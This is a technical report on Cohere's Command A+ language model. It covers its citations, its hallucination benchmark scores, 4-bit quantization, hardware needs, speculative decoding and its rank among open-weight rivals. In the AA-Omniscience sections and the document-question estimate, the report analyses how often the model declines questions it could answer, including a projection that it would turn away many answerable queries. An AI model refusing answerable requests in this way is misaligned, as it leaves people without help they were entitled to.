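If a single call returns several documents, the closing tag can list more than one result from it.

Developers who use Cohere's hosted service receive a plain answer and a separate list of citations, so they don't have to process the tags. Each citation contains the cited words, their position in the answer and the source. Cohere's *Citations for tool use (function calling)* gives the example "It is currently 24°C in Madrid and 28°C in Brasilia." The first citation covers characters 16 to 20, which are "24°C", and includes the weather data for Madrid. An application can use this citation to make the temperature a link.

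### What a citation proves

A citation gives the reader a pointer to a source. It does not guarantee that the source supports the sentence.

Suppose the leave policy allows employees with at least a year of service to take 20 weeks. The model tells the employee in Madrid that she can take 20 weeks and cites the policy. If she joined six months ago, the answer is wrong, even though the citation leads to the right document and the number matches. The model could also cite an outdated version of the policy, or subtract incorrectly in the sales example while citing both of the right results. A simple program could confirm that "20 weeks" appears in the source, but someone still has to read the passage to notice the missing condition.

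When an application displays an answer as the model writes it, the developer can choose between two citation modes. In "accurate" mode, the model finishes its answer before adding citations. In "fast" mode, it adds them as it writes, with "slightly less precision in citation relevance", according to Cohere's *RAG Citations*.

Command A+ may leave some statements uncited, although VentureBeat wrote that it links "every factual claim" to its source. In Cohere Labs' own example, the model gives a date from the database result without citing it. An answer with no citations at all probably came from the model's memory, since Cohere says its service returns none when the model couldn't use the documents.

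Cohere has not published a score for how often Command A+ cites a passage that really supports its statement.

### The missing retrieval benchmark

In its launch post, Cohere listed retrieval among the areas where Command A+ outperforms the earlier Command A models. The post has no score on ChatRAGBench, HotPotQA or any other public retrieval test, and neither do the release note, documentation or model card.

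The closest evidence is the internal North test of questions about company files, but it doesn't show whether Command A+ reads a set of passages more accurately than Command A. Cohere used the test to compare Command A+ with Command A Reasoning, and the result also depends on how well a model plans and calls tools.

Command A+ is probably at least as good as Command A on questions that take several searches, given its large gains in tool use. The case is weaker for simple questions, where Command A already scored above 90% on two tests and had little room to improve. Command A still has the advantage of a longer context window, which fits about 25 passages of 10,000 tokens, compared with 12 for Command A+. On RULER, a test of finding information in long inputs, Command A still scored 84.6 at 256,000 tokens, a length that Command A+ doesn't accept.

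### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a test of what models know without looking anything up in *AA-Omniscience*. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the easy ones.

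The model has no documents or tools. According to its instructions, the answer should be short, and admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. The correct answer to one question, the heating value of coal coke (a fuel) to one decimal place, is 24.8. Another language model grades the responses and would mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

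If c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of questions the model declined, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the percentage of questions to which the model gave a wrong answer, out of all those it didn't answer correctly. The non-hallucination rate is 100% minus this figure.

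According to Artificial Analysis, Command A+ had an accuracy of 9% at release and a non-hallucination rate of 86%, the highest of any model by about three points. Out of every 1,000 questions, it answered 90 correctly and gave wrong answers to 14% of the other 910, or about 127. Its net score is therefore 100 × (90 − 127) / 1,000, or about −4.

Command A+ gave a correct or incorrect answer to only about 217 of the 1,000 questions, and 127 of those answers, or about 59%, were wrong. The 86% is therefore not the share of its answers that were right.

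### Coming first by declining

A model that declined every question would have a perfect non-hallucination rate and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The table shows how several real models compare, using their published accuracy and hallucination rates:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Net score | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
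|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | 9% | 13% | 78% | −4 | 59% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 56% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 72% | −12 | 72% |
| Always declines | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | none |

GPT-5 answered more than four times as many questions correctly as Command A+, but its net score was lower because it guessed so often. Command A+ gave far fewer answers, and they were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

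Very small models can do well in the same way. Less than a week after the launch of Command A+, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of −1 for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, which declined most questions. By August, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, followed by another small model, G9v3-3B, at 12% and Command A+ at 14%.

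In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores are not directly comparable with older ones. On the revised test, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, and Command A+ is no longer in the top three, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it gets about 12% of all questions wrong, close to the share for Command A+ on the old test. Yet its hallucination rate is over 50%, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly.

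### Ignorance or useful caution?

The result for Command A+ could mean that the model knows few facts. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models usually recall more, but Command A+, with 218 billion parameters, was only one point more accurate than MiniCPM5-2B, which has about two billion. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5 9B reached 16%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

A more favourable reading is that Command A+ is cautious. Artificial Analysis describes it as a model that "knows its limits". Caution would suit a system that can look things up, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can search instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge and few hallucinations may work well with tools for this reason.

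Both readings could be true. One way to test them would be to make Command A+ answer the questions it declined. If it got almost none right, its low accuracy would reflect a lack of knowledge, and declining would have been correct. If it got about 41% right, the same as on the questions it did answer, its score would greatly understate its knowledge, and its refusals would be a poor guide to which questions it can answer.

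Even a model that is good at admitting ignorance may need some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues note that a model has to understand context and acronyms to write a good query. If an employee asks whether a project needs a DPIA, a model that doesn't know the acronym means "data protection impact assessment" may miss a policy that uses only the full name. To measure this, testers would have to give Command A+ a search tool and record when it searched, what it searched for and whether its answer matched the documents.

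Cohere could also repeat its 2025 test of answerable and unanswerable questions to see whether the model's caution carries over to documents. Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions and the files contain answers to 900 of them. At the rates Cohere measured, Command A would wrongly turn away 36 of the 900 and try to answer 9 of the other 100. Command R+ Refresh would try to answer only 5 of those 100, but it would turn away 198 answerable questions. If Command A+ is as cautious with documents as Command R+ Refresh was, it would give four fewer bad answers than Command A but turn away 162 more answerable questions.

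## What it takes to run Command A+

Command A+ has almost twice as many parameters as any earlier Command A model, and its full-precision version needs eight H100s. Cohere also offers a compressed version that runs on two H100s, or on one B200, a newer Nvidia GPU with about 180 gigabytes of memory.

Two H100s are fewer than a company would need to run three separate specialist models. But Cohere had said that Command A Reasoning could run on one, so a customer who used only that model now needs more hardware.

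### The memory arithmetic

Quantization means storing a model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. At 16 bits each, the 218 billion parameters of Command A+ take up 436 gigabytes, and at 8 bits they take up 218 gigabytes. Cohere's 4-bit format uses about 4.5 bits per parameter because it also stores scaling factors. At that rate, the whole model would take up about 123 gigabytes.

The actual 4-bit version is probably closer to 140 gigabytes, because Cohere compressed only the experts. The published sizes imply that the routed experts have about 206 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 12 billion:

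206 billion × 4.5 bits + 12 billion × 16 bits ≈ 116 GB + 24 GB = 140 GB

The GPU counts in this table are the minimums Cohere Labs gives. The leftover memory is the total memory on those GPUs minus the size of the weights.

| Version | Weights | H100s | Memory left | B200s | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 436 GB | 8 | 204 GB | 4 | 284 GB |
| 8-bit | 218 GB | 4 | 102 GB | 2 | 142 GB |
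| 4-bit | about 140 GB | 2 | 20 GB | 1 | 40 GB |

Six H100s could hold the 16-bit weights, but the software usually splits a model evenly over two, four or eight GPUs.

The leftover memory limits how many people can use the model at once, since the model stores intermediate results for every conversation. If each layer stores 4 kilobytes per token, a common size, and the sliding window is 4,096 tokens, a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes about 4.6 gigabytes. Two H100s would have room for at most four such conversations, and eight H100s running the 16-bit version would have room for about 44. Short chats take much less memory, but a company whose staff work on long documents would need more than the minimum hardware.

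### How the 4-bit version works

Cohere uses NVFP4, a format from Nvidia. A 4-bit number in this format can take only 15 values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and the negatives of the last seven. To fit the model's weights to these values, the format divides them into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own 8-bit scale, as Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*. The scale adds 8/16, or half a bit, to each weight.

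In the simplest method, the largest weight in a block becomes 6. If that weight is 0.30, the scale is 0.05, and other weights in the block round like this:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.05 | Nearest allowed value | Weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.300 |
| 0.23 | 4.6 | 4 | 0.200 |
| 0.11 | 2.2 | 2 | 0.100 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole block. Small blocks limit the damage to 15 neighbours.

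Cohere calls this version "W4A4", which means the activations also have 4 bits. Activations are the numbers the model calculates as it runs, such as the vector for each token. Cohere left the attention layers and their stored results at full precision. Compressing everything outside the experts too would have saved only about 17 gigabytes.

Rounding is riskier for a reasoning model because the model writes so much before it answers. If rounding causes the model to make a mistake once in every 100,000 tokens, it will affect about 0.5% of 500-token responses but 26% of 30,000-token ones.

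To reduce these errors, Cohere trained the 4-bit model to imitate the original, a method called quantization-aware distillation. Both models read the same text and give a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the 4-bit model to reduce this measure of the difference:

loss = sum over all tokens y of p(y) × log[ p(y) / q(y) ]

Here p is the original model's probability and q is the 4-bit model's. The loss is zero when the probabilities match. If the original gives two tokens 70% and 30% and the 4-bit model gives them 60% and 40%, the loss is about 0.02.

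During this training, a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the program gets no signal about which way to adjust it. Cohere's program therefore rounds the numbers when it runs the model but ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustments.

Xin and colleagues at Nvidia found that distillation, which trains the 4-bit model to imitate the original, works better than training it on correct answers again. In one experiment, training on correct answers matched the original model's average error on the text, but the model's probabilities differed from the original's by 0.311 on the measure above, compared with 0.004 for distillation. Training on correct answers was especially harmful to models that had learned through reinforcement learning, as Command A+ did.

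### Does compression reduce quality?

Cohere describes the differences in quality between its three versions as "imperceptible", but neither the launch post nor the model card gives separate benchmark scores for them. Xin and colleagues did publish scores for Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia MoE model with 30 billion parameters:

| Test | 16-bit | 4-bit, no further training | 4-bit after distillation |
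|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.1 | 85.0 | 87.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 35.9 | 31.3 | 34.3 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 33.0 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 72.1 | 68.9 | 68.9 |

Distillation recovered most of the loss on three tests and none on LiveCodeBench. Command A+ may well lose less, since it is seven times as large and the format generally hurts bigger models less. Red Hat (2026) also found more variation in small models.

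Long tasks are the main concern. Cohere's *Production-Ready W4A8* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to compress a model to 4-bit weights, which made the model noticeably worse in North. Most failures were in agentic tasks with long contexts, often well beyond 20,000 tokens. Cohere had set the rounding using sample chats of at most 2,000 tokens. It fixed the problem by using longer samples from real agentic work and leaving out repetitive text such as tool descriptions.

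A user on Nvidia's developer forum found a similar pattern in other models. In *Update for NVFP4 Model conversion to use W4A16 instead of W4A4*, the user reports that rounding both the activations and the weights changed the output two to four times as much as rounding the weights alone, especially after about 10,000 tokens. The user measured how much the probabilities changed, not how many answers were wrong.

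As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have compared the versions of Command A+ on long agentic tasks. Salomone and colleagues got nearly the same results from the 4-bit and 16-bit versions, but they were studying the effect of disabling experts. Two users reported on the Cohere Labs page that the 4-bit version's tool calls failed in a coding program called opencode. One of them, who ran the model on eight RTX 3090 gaming cards, said the calls worked in another program. That suggests a fault in the software that reads the calls, not in the compressed weights.

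### Four-bit activations on an H100

The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. In theory, this is up to four times as fast as 16-bit calculation, according to Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, though converting the activations to 4 bits reduces the gain.

H100s, from the older Hopper generation, have no circuits for 4-bit multiplication. Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* lists only Blackwell GPUs as supporting NVFP4. The 4-bit version of Command A+ still runs on H100s because the software can store the weights in 4 bits and convert them to a larger format just before each multiplication. The activations then stay at higher precision.

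A customer with H100s therefore saves memory but probably misses much of the speedup. ThakiCloud's *Qwen3 Coder 30B A3B NVFP4* reports that a smaller model ran this way on Hopper GPUs at 0.85 times the speed of its 8-bit equivalent. Quality may be slightly better than on a B200, though, because the activations aren't rounded and so don't add errors.

Cohere has developed a faster method for Hopper that uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. It measured speedups of up to 58% for the first token and 45% for each later one, compared with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. None of the three versions of Command A+ that Cohere Labs lists uses this format.

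### What "up to 63% faster" means

Cohere compared the speed of Command A+ and Command A Reasoning on a server with eight B200 GPUs. The models answered programming questions from LiveCodeBench, with prompts of about 3,000 tokens and answers of up to 8,000. At the same precision and number of simultaneous requests, Command A+ generated up to 63% more tokens per second, and the wait for the first token was up to 17% shorter. Cohere says the 4-bit version increases speed by a further 47% and shortens the wait by a further 13%.

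The 4-bit version needs only one B200, and Cohere has not published the same comparison for one B200 or two H100s.

In its release notes, Cohere instead claims up to 110% more throughput and 30% less latency than Command A Reasoning. These are the sums of the other figures (63 + 47 = 110 and 17 + 13 = 30). Adding them is correct if Cohere measured every gain against Command A Reasoning at the same load. If the 47% is a gain over a higher-precision version of Command A+, throughput would be 1.63 × 1.47 = 2.40 times that of Command A Reasoning, or 140% more.

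Multiplying would also be wrong if the two "up to" figures came from different loads, as these invented speeds show:

| Tokens per second for each user | 1 user | 64 users |
|---|---|---|
| Command A Reasoning | 100 | 40 |
| Command A+, same precision | 163 (+63%) | 52 (+30%) |
| Command A+, 4-bit | 179 (+10%) | 76 (+47%) |
| Total gain | 79% | 91% |

The new model brings a gain of up to 63% and compression up to 47%, but no user gets both maximum gains. The largest total gain is 91%, well below the 140% that the two maximums would give if combined.

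Even 63% may seem small, given that Command A+ uses 25 billion parameters per token and Command A Reasoning uses 111 billion. One reason it isn't larger is that tokens from different requests need different experts. In a Cohere MoE model with the same number of experts as Command A+, 16 simultaneous requests used about 59 of the 128 experts in a layer, and 64 requests used about 96. At those rates, Command A+ would read about 107 billion parameters from memory at each step with 16 requests and 167 billion with 64. Command A Reasoning, a dense model, reads 111 billion regardless of the number of requests. Command A+ still does much less arithmetic per token, which matters most under heavy load.

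Artificial Analysis measured about 281 tokens per second for Command A+ on Cohere's own service. This confirms that the model can be fast, but it doesn't show how much faster it is than Command A Reasoning.

### Speculative decoding

Cohere reports another speedup of 1.5 to 1.6 times from speculative decoding. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft is "within thirty days" and the large model would have written "within 15 days", the large model keeps "within", replaces "thirty" with "15" and discards the rest. That pass produces two tokens instead of one. The method doesn't reduce quality, because the large model rejects any guess that doesn't fit its own probabilities.

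The speedup depends on how many tokens each round produces and how long the round takes:

speedup = L / (V + D)

L is the average number of tokens per round. V is the time for the checking pass and D the time for drafting, both as multiples of an ordinary pass. Cohere's *Why MoE models get more from speculative decoding* (2026) reports measurements for the company's MoE model. With three draft tokens and a single request, L was 2.73, V was 1.25 and D was about 0.15, which gives a speedup of about 1.95. With two requests, V rose to about 1.54, which would reduce the speedup to about 1.6 if the other values stayed the same.

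Checking several tokens takes little extra time when the GPU spends most of its time reading weights from memory. A dense model reads the same weights for four tokens as for one. An MoE model may need more experts for the extra tokens, but this matters less when many users have already brought most of the experts into use. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MoESD*, estimate the number of experts in use from the total number E, the number per token K, and the number of tokens t:

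experts in use = E × [1 − (1 − K/E)ᵗ]

With 128 experts and eight per token, the formula gives:

| Simultaneous requests | Experts for an ordinary pass | Experts for checking four tokens per request | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 29 | 3.6 times |
| 8 | 52 | 112 | 2.2 times |
| 32 | 112 | 128 | 1.1 times |
| 64 | 126 | 128 | 1.02 times |

At 32 or 64 requests, checking the draft requires hardly any extra reading. At still higher loads, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the benefit disappears. Huang and colleagues measured a speedup of up to 2.29 times at moderate loads on Alibaba's Qwen2-57B.

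The formula assumes that the model assigns experts to tokens at random, but neighbouring tokens often use the same ones. In Cohere's model, they shared about three of their eight experts, so checking four tokens for a single request used about 20 experts rather than the 29 the formula gives.

Later research suggests that moderate loads are not always best. In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Cohere researchers Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) tested ten MoE models from other companies, but not Command A+. Many of the models with small experts gained most from speculative decoding when handling just one request at a time. In Qwen3-30B, for example, the experts hold 67% of the weights but take only 33% of the running time on an H100, so reading extra experts takes less time than their size suggests.

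Cohere's *Hardware-aware dynamic speculative decoding* (2026) tested both Command A+ and Command A. For Command A, drafting three tokens per round was slower than not drafting at 128 and 256 requests. Adjusting the number of draft tokens to the load removed this slowdown. Command A+ gained nothing extra from the adjustment, even though the system chose five draft tokens at some moderate loads. Cohere thinks this was because the draft model's later guesses were not accurate enough.

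Customers may have to set up speculative decoding themselves, because the command Cohere Labs gives for starting the 4-bit version in vLLM doesn't turn it on.

### A higher minimum and a shorter window

Command A+ needs at least two H100s to run with a 128K context window, one more than Cohere advised for Command A Reasoning at launch. Cohere later advised four H100s for production use, so the increase is less certain.

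The maximum input length also fell from 256K tokens to 128K, or from roughly 320 pages of English to 160, and adding GPUs does not raise it. A company that used to compare two 120-page contracts in one request now has to split them or search for the relevant passages first. The new tokenizer makes up for part of this in some languages, such as Arabic, where 128K tokens hold about as much text as 160K did before.

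Owners of older GPUs may also have trouble. SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 that Command A could run on two A100s. A user who tried the 8-bit version of Command A+ on four A100s got gibberish, although the 4-bit version worked. Cohere Labs replied that it had tested the model on H100s and B200s and that the fault seemed specific to the A100, which can't calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers directly.

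### One deployment or three

Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, while the three specialist models, Command A Reasoning, Command A Vision and Command A Translate, have 334 billion in total. The table shows how many H100s Command A+ and the specialists need at each precision. The 4-bit row uses Cohere's lowest figures, and the specialists' counts in the other rows are calculated from the size of their weights.

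| Precision | Three specialists | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 3 | 2 |
| 8-bit | 6 | 4 |
| 16-bit | 12 | 8 |

Command A+ needs a third fewer GPUs in each case. A company that replaces only two specialists saves no GPUs at 4 bits, and one that replaces a single specialist has to add a GPU.

Customers of Model Vault, Cohere's managed hosting service, pay an hourly rate for every GPU that each copy of a model uses, according to Cohere's *Supported Models*. At a hypothetical rate of $4 an hour, one H100 would cost $2,920 for a month of 730 hours. Three specialists would cost $8,760, and Command A+ $5,840.

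A single model also makes better use of the hardware when demand is uneven. With separate models, the GPU for translation may sit idle while requests for reasoning wait in a queue. But two H100s running Command A+ have only about 20 gigabytes left for conversations, while three H100s running one specialist each, also at 4.5 bits per parameter, have about 52 gigabytes. A busy company might therefore need four H100s for Command A+, which is more than the minimum for the three specialists. Cohere's *Private Deployment* says the company gives each private customer specific hardware requirements, so a customer may not buy the published minimum.

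## Command A+ among open-weight rivals

Artificial Analysis uses a composite benchmark, the Intelligence Index, to compare language models from different companies. Command A+'s score fell from 37 in May 2026 to 6 in November because Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised every test in the index, not because the model had got worse.

Even in May, many open-weight models scored higher than Command A+, and some of them fit on a single GPU.

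### What the index measured in May

From January to June 2026, Artificial Analysis used version 4.0 of the index, which combined ten tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce documents, spreadsheets and diagrams for office tasks |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Talk a customer through a phone repair |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete technical tasks in a terminal |
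| Coding | SciCode | Write programs for scientific problems |
| General | AA-LCR | Answer questions about long documents |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts or admit ignorance |
| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from many fields |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
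| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solve unpublished physics problems at PhD level |

Nine of the tests check a model's work against a correct answer or a fixed requirement, while GDPval-AA compares models with each other. Two models do the same office task, a third model picks the better result, and each model's wins and losses determine its Elo rating, as in chess.

Version 4.0 of the index had dropped three older tests because the best models had nearly mastered them, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. One was AIME 2025, so Cohere's 90% on that contest did not count toward its index score of 37. The change also lowered scores overall, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*.

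### Who scored near 37

Artificial Analysis rated Command A+ level with Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku and just above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* gave the score as just under 37, level with two more open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Medium 3.5. The best proprietary models scored about 60 at the time.

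The next table compares Command A+ with open-weight models available that month. All scores are from version 4.0. Most come from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the full ranking dated 31 May. The MiniMax score comes from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). For models that the ranking lists at several reasoning settings, the table gives the highest score.

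The GPU column estimates how many H100s each model needs if stored at the 4.5 bits per parameter of Cohere's compressed format, rounded up to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The estimate covers only the weights, so a developer's own minimum may be higher.

| Model | Country | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence | H100s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Permissive | 8 | 54 |
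| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | China | 1 trillion | 42 billion | Permissive | 8 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Permissive | 16 | 52 |
| GLM-5.1 | China | about 750 billion | about 40 billion | MIT | 8 | 51 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 230 billion | 10 billion | Developer's own | 2 | 50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | China | 27 billion | 27 billion | Apache 2.0 | 1 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | China | 397 billion | 17 billion | Apache 2.0 | 4 | 45 |
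| Gemma 4 31B | US | 31 billion | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 | 1 | 39 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 128 billion | 128 billion | Developer's own | 1 | 39 |
| **Command A+** | Canada | 218 billion | 25 billion | Apache 2.0 | 2 | 37 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 120 billion | 12 billion | Developer's own | 1 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 117 billion | 5 billion | Apache 2.0 | 1 | 33 |

The estimate for gpt-oss-120b matches a statement by Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison (2025), that the model runs on a single H100. Mistral Medium 3.5 would leave only about 8 gigabytes free on one H100, so in practice it needs at least two.

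The leading models could also take in more text. Kimi K2.6 has a context window of 256K tokens, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro have windows of a million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). Artificial Analysis lists 192K for Command A+, which matches Cohere's input limit of 128K tokens plus its output limit of 64K.

### "Outperforming other leading open models"

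Cohere wrote in its launch post that Command A+ had scored 37 on the index, "outperforming other leading open models". The table does not support this as a general claim, since Command A+ beat two of the 11 rivals and lost to nine. The gap to Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Medium 3.5 was only about two points, but Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro were 17 points ahead.

Cohere did not name the rivals in the text of its post. The sentence's footnote instead lists the Nvidia software Cohere used for training. The only outside model in the chart captions is OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that chart compares tokenizers. Command A+ beat gpt-oss-120b by four points on the index.

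Cohere's claim would be closer to the truth if it covered only models from outside China. Three weeks before the launch, Artificial Analysis reported that Chinese companies had made the top ten open-weight models. The two best from elsewhere were Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super, and Command A+ ranked between them. But by the end of May, Mistral Medium 3.5 also ranked ahead of it.

Command A+ does seem to have led the narrower group of open-weight models from outside China with more than 150 billion parameters. Trinity Large Thinking, from the American company Arcee AI, and K-EXAONE, from South Korea's LG, each scored 32, and Mistral Large 3 scored 23. Leading this group is a weak basis for calling Command A+ a leader, because customers gain nothing from a model's size in itself.

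### Strengths and weaknesses behind the total

The total combines widely different scores on individual tests. In independent testing, Command A+ did best on phone support (81% on τ²-Bench Telecom), graduate-level science questions (76% on GPQA Diamond) and following instructions (74% on IFBench). GPQA Diamond is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

Command A+ did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam (about 11%), Terminal-Bench Hard (about 25%) and SciCode (about 38%). Artificial Analysis had tested the three leading open-weight models on the same version of the index a few weeks earlier:

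| Test | Command A+ | Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11% | 34–36% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 25% | 43–46% | 61% |
| AA-Omniscience (net score) | −4 | −10 to +6 | +20 |

Artificial Analysis ran 44 tasks from Terminal-Bench Hard, three times each. On average, Command A+ solved about 11 of them, while the leading open-weight models solved 19 or 20. On AA-Omniscience, Command A+ scored about as well as they did only because it declined so many questions.

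Command A+ was fast for its score. On Cohere's service it generated 281 tokens per second, more than Claude 4.5 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and xAI's Grok 4.3, though Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 304. This speed depends on Cohere's servers as well as the model. By November, Artificial Analysis measured 172 tokens per second.

The index also leaves out much of what Cohere merged into the model. Artificial Analysis describes the index as mainly a test of English text and measures visual and multilingual ability separately. Neither translation nor citation accuracy counts toward the score. On MMMU-Pro, one of the separate image tests, Command A+ scored 63%, between Claude 4.5 Haiku (59%) and GPT-5.4 nano (65%).

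### From 37 to 6

The weights that Cohere released in May are still the same, but Artificial Analysis changed the index several times in the following months. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, one of the open-weight leaders in May, also lost points with each change for which it has a score:

| Version of the index | Command A+ | MiMo-V2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (May) | 37 | 54 |
| 4.1 (June to August) | 23 | 42 |
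| 4.3 (September and October) | 13 | 26 |
| 5.0 (November) | 6 | none given |

The 23 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Inkling (xhigh)とCommand A+*, a Japanese comparison page from August, and the 13 from Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Command A+*, a Portuguese page from late October. The two models' scores may not have been measured under exactly the same conditions, because there were small updates within versions 4.1 and 4.3.

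Most of the changes made the index harder. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench because it no longer distinguished between the best models, and replaced τ²-Bench Telecom and Terminal-Bench Hard with more difficult tests. It removed GPQA Diamond in September. By then, the index had lost all three tests on which Command A+ had scored above 70%. It also lost SciCode and AA-LCR in October.

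Raschka (2026) warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The fall from 37 to 6 is entirely due to changes in the tests, since the model stayed the same. But Command A+ also fell further behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro. It scored 69% as high as that model in May and only half as high by the autumn, so the harder tests revealed weaknesses that were partly hidden in the earlier ones.

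### What version 5 tests

Version 5 has nine tests, again in four equal categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. It relies mostly on private datasets, which companies cannot easily train their models on. Opper lists the scores of Command A+ on eight of the tests. Multiplying each score by its weight shows how little they add to the total:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Command A+ | Points added |
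|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Complete tasks from office projects lasting several weeks | 15% | Elo 356 | 0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real software well enough for its maintainers to accept | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research in a terminal | 15% | 0% | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete long technical tasks in a terminal | 10% | 1% | 0.1 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | 3% | 0.3 |
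| HLE-Diamond | Answer a revised set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out tasks across several business applications | 5% | 2% | 0.1 |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | 1% | 0.05 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts or admit ignorance | 15% | see below | about 5 |

The first eight tests contribute only about one point. Opper gives the total as 6.2, so AA-Omniscience must contribute the other five or so. A third of that test's weight is for not giving wrong answers. A model that declined every question would get all 5 of those points and fail everything else, so Command A+ scores only about one point more than such a model.

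A model can do much of the work in several of these tests and still score near zero, because they give no credit for partial success. In GDP.pdf, the average task comes with 46 pages and 13 requirements, and the model has to meet all 13. A model that met each requirement 70% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 1% of such tasks (0.7¹³), which is what Command A+ scored. The models receive the extracted text of every page, so the test measures how well they handle long documents more than how well they read scans.

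AA-Briefcase has a similar floor. A task may come with thousands of files, such as spreadsheets, emails and chat logs, and the model can take up to 500 steps. Artificial Analysis converts the Elo rating with this formula:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

Command A+ is rated 356 on a scale that sets GPT-5.5, at its medium reasoning setting, to 1000. By the usual Elo formula, Command A+ would win about 2% of its comparisons with that version of GPT-5.5. In the index, its rating converts to a negative number, which becomes zero. Any model rated below 500 gets the same zero, so this part of the index can't be used to tell a weak model from a much weaker one.

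AutomationBench-AA is more worrying for Cohere because it resembles the work the company promotes. It has 657 tasks in areas such as finance, human resources and customer support, set in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other programs. The model must find the right functions in each program itself. It gets credit for each objective it completes, but none if it breaks a rule, such as by changing a record it should have left alone. Command A+ scored 2%. Artificial Analysis reported 62% for GLM-5.3, a newer and larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

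A high score on τ²-Bench Telecom, which gives the agent a fixed set of tools and written instructions, was evidently a poor predictor of performance on this broader kind of tool use. AutomationBench-AA's strict scoring may hide some partial successes, but GLM-5.3 was scored the same way.

### The median of 23

In November, Artificial Analysis put Command A+ well below the median of 23 for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. In late October, under version 4.3, Command A+ scored 13 and the median was 19.

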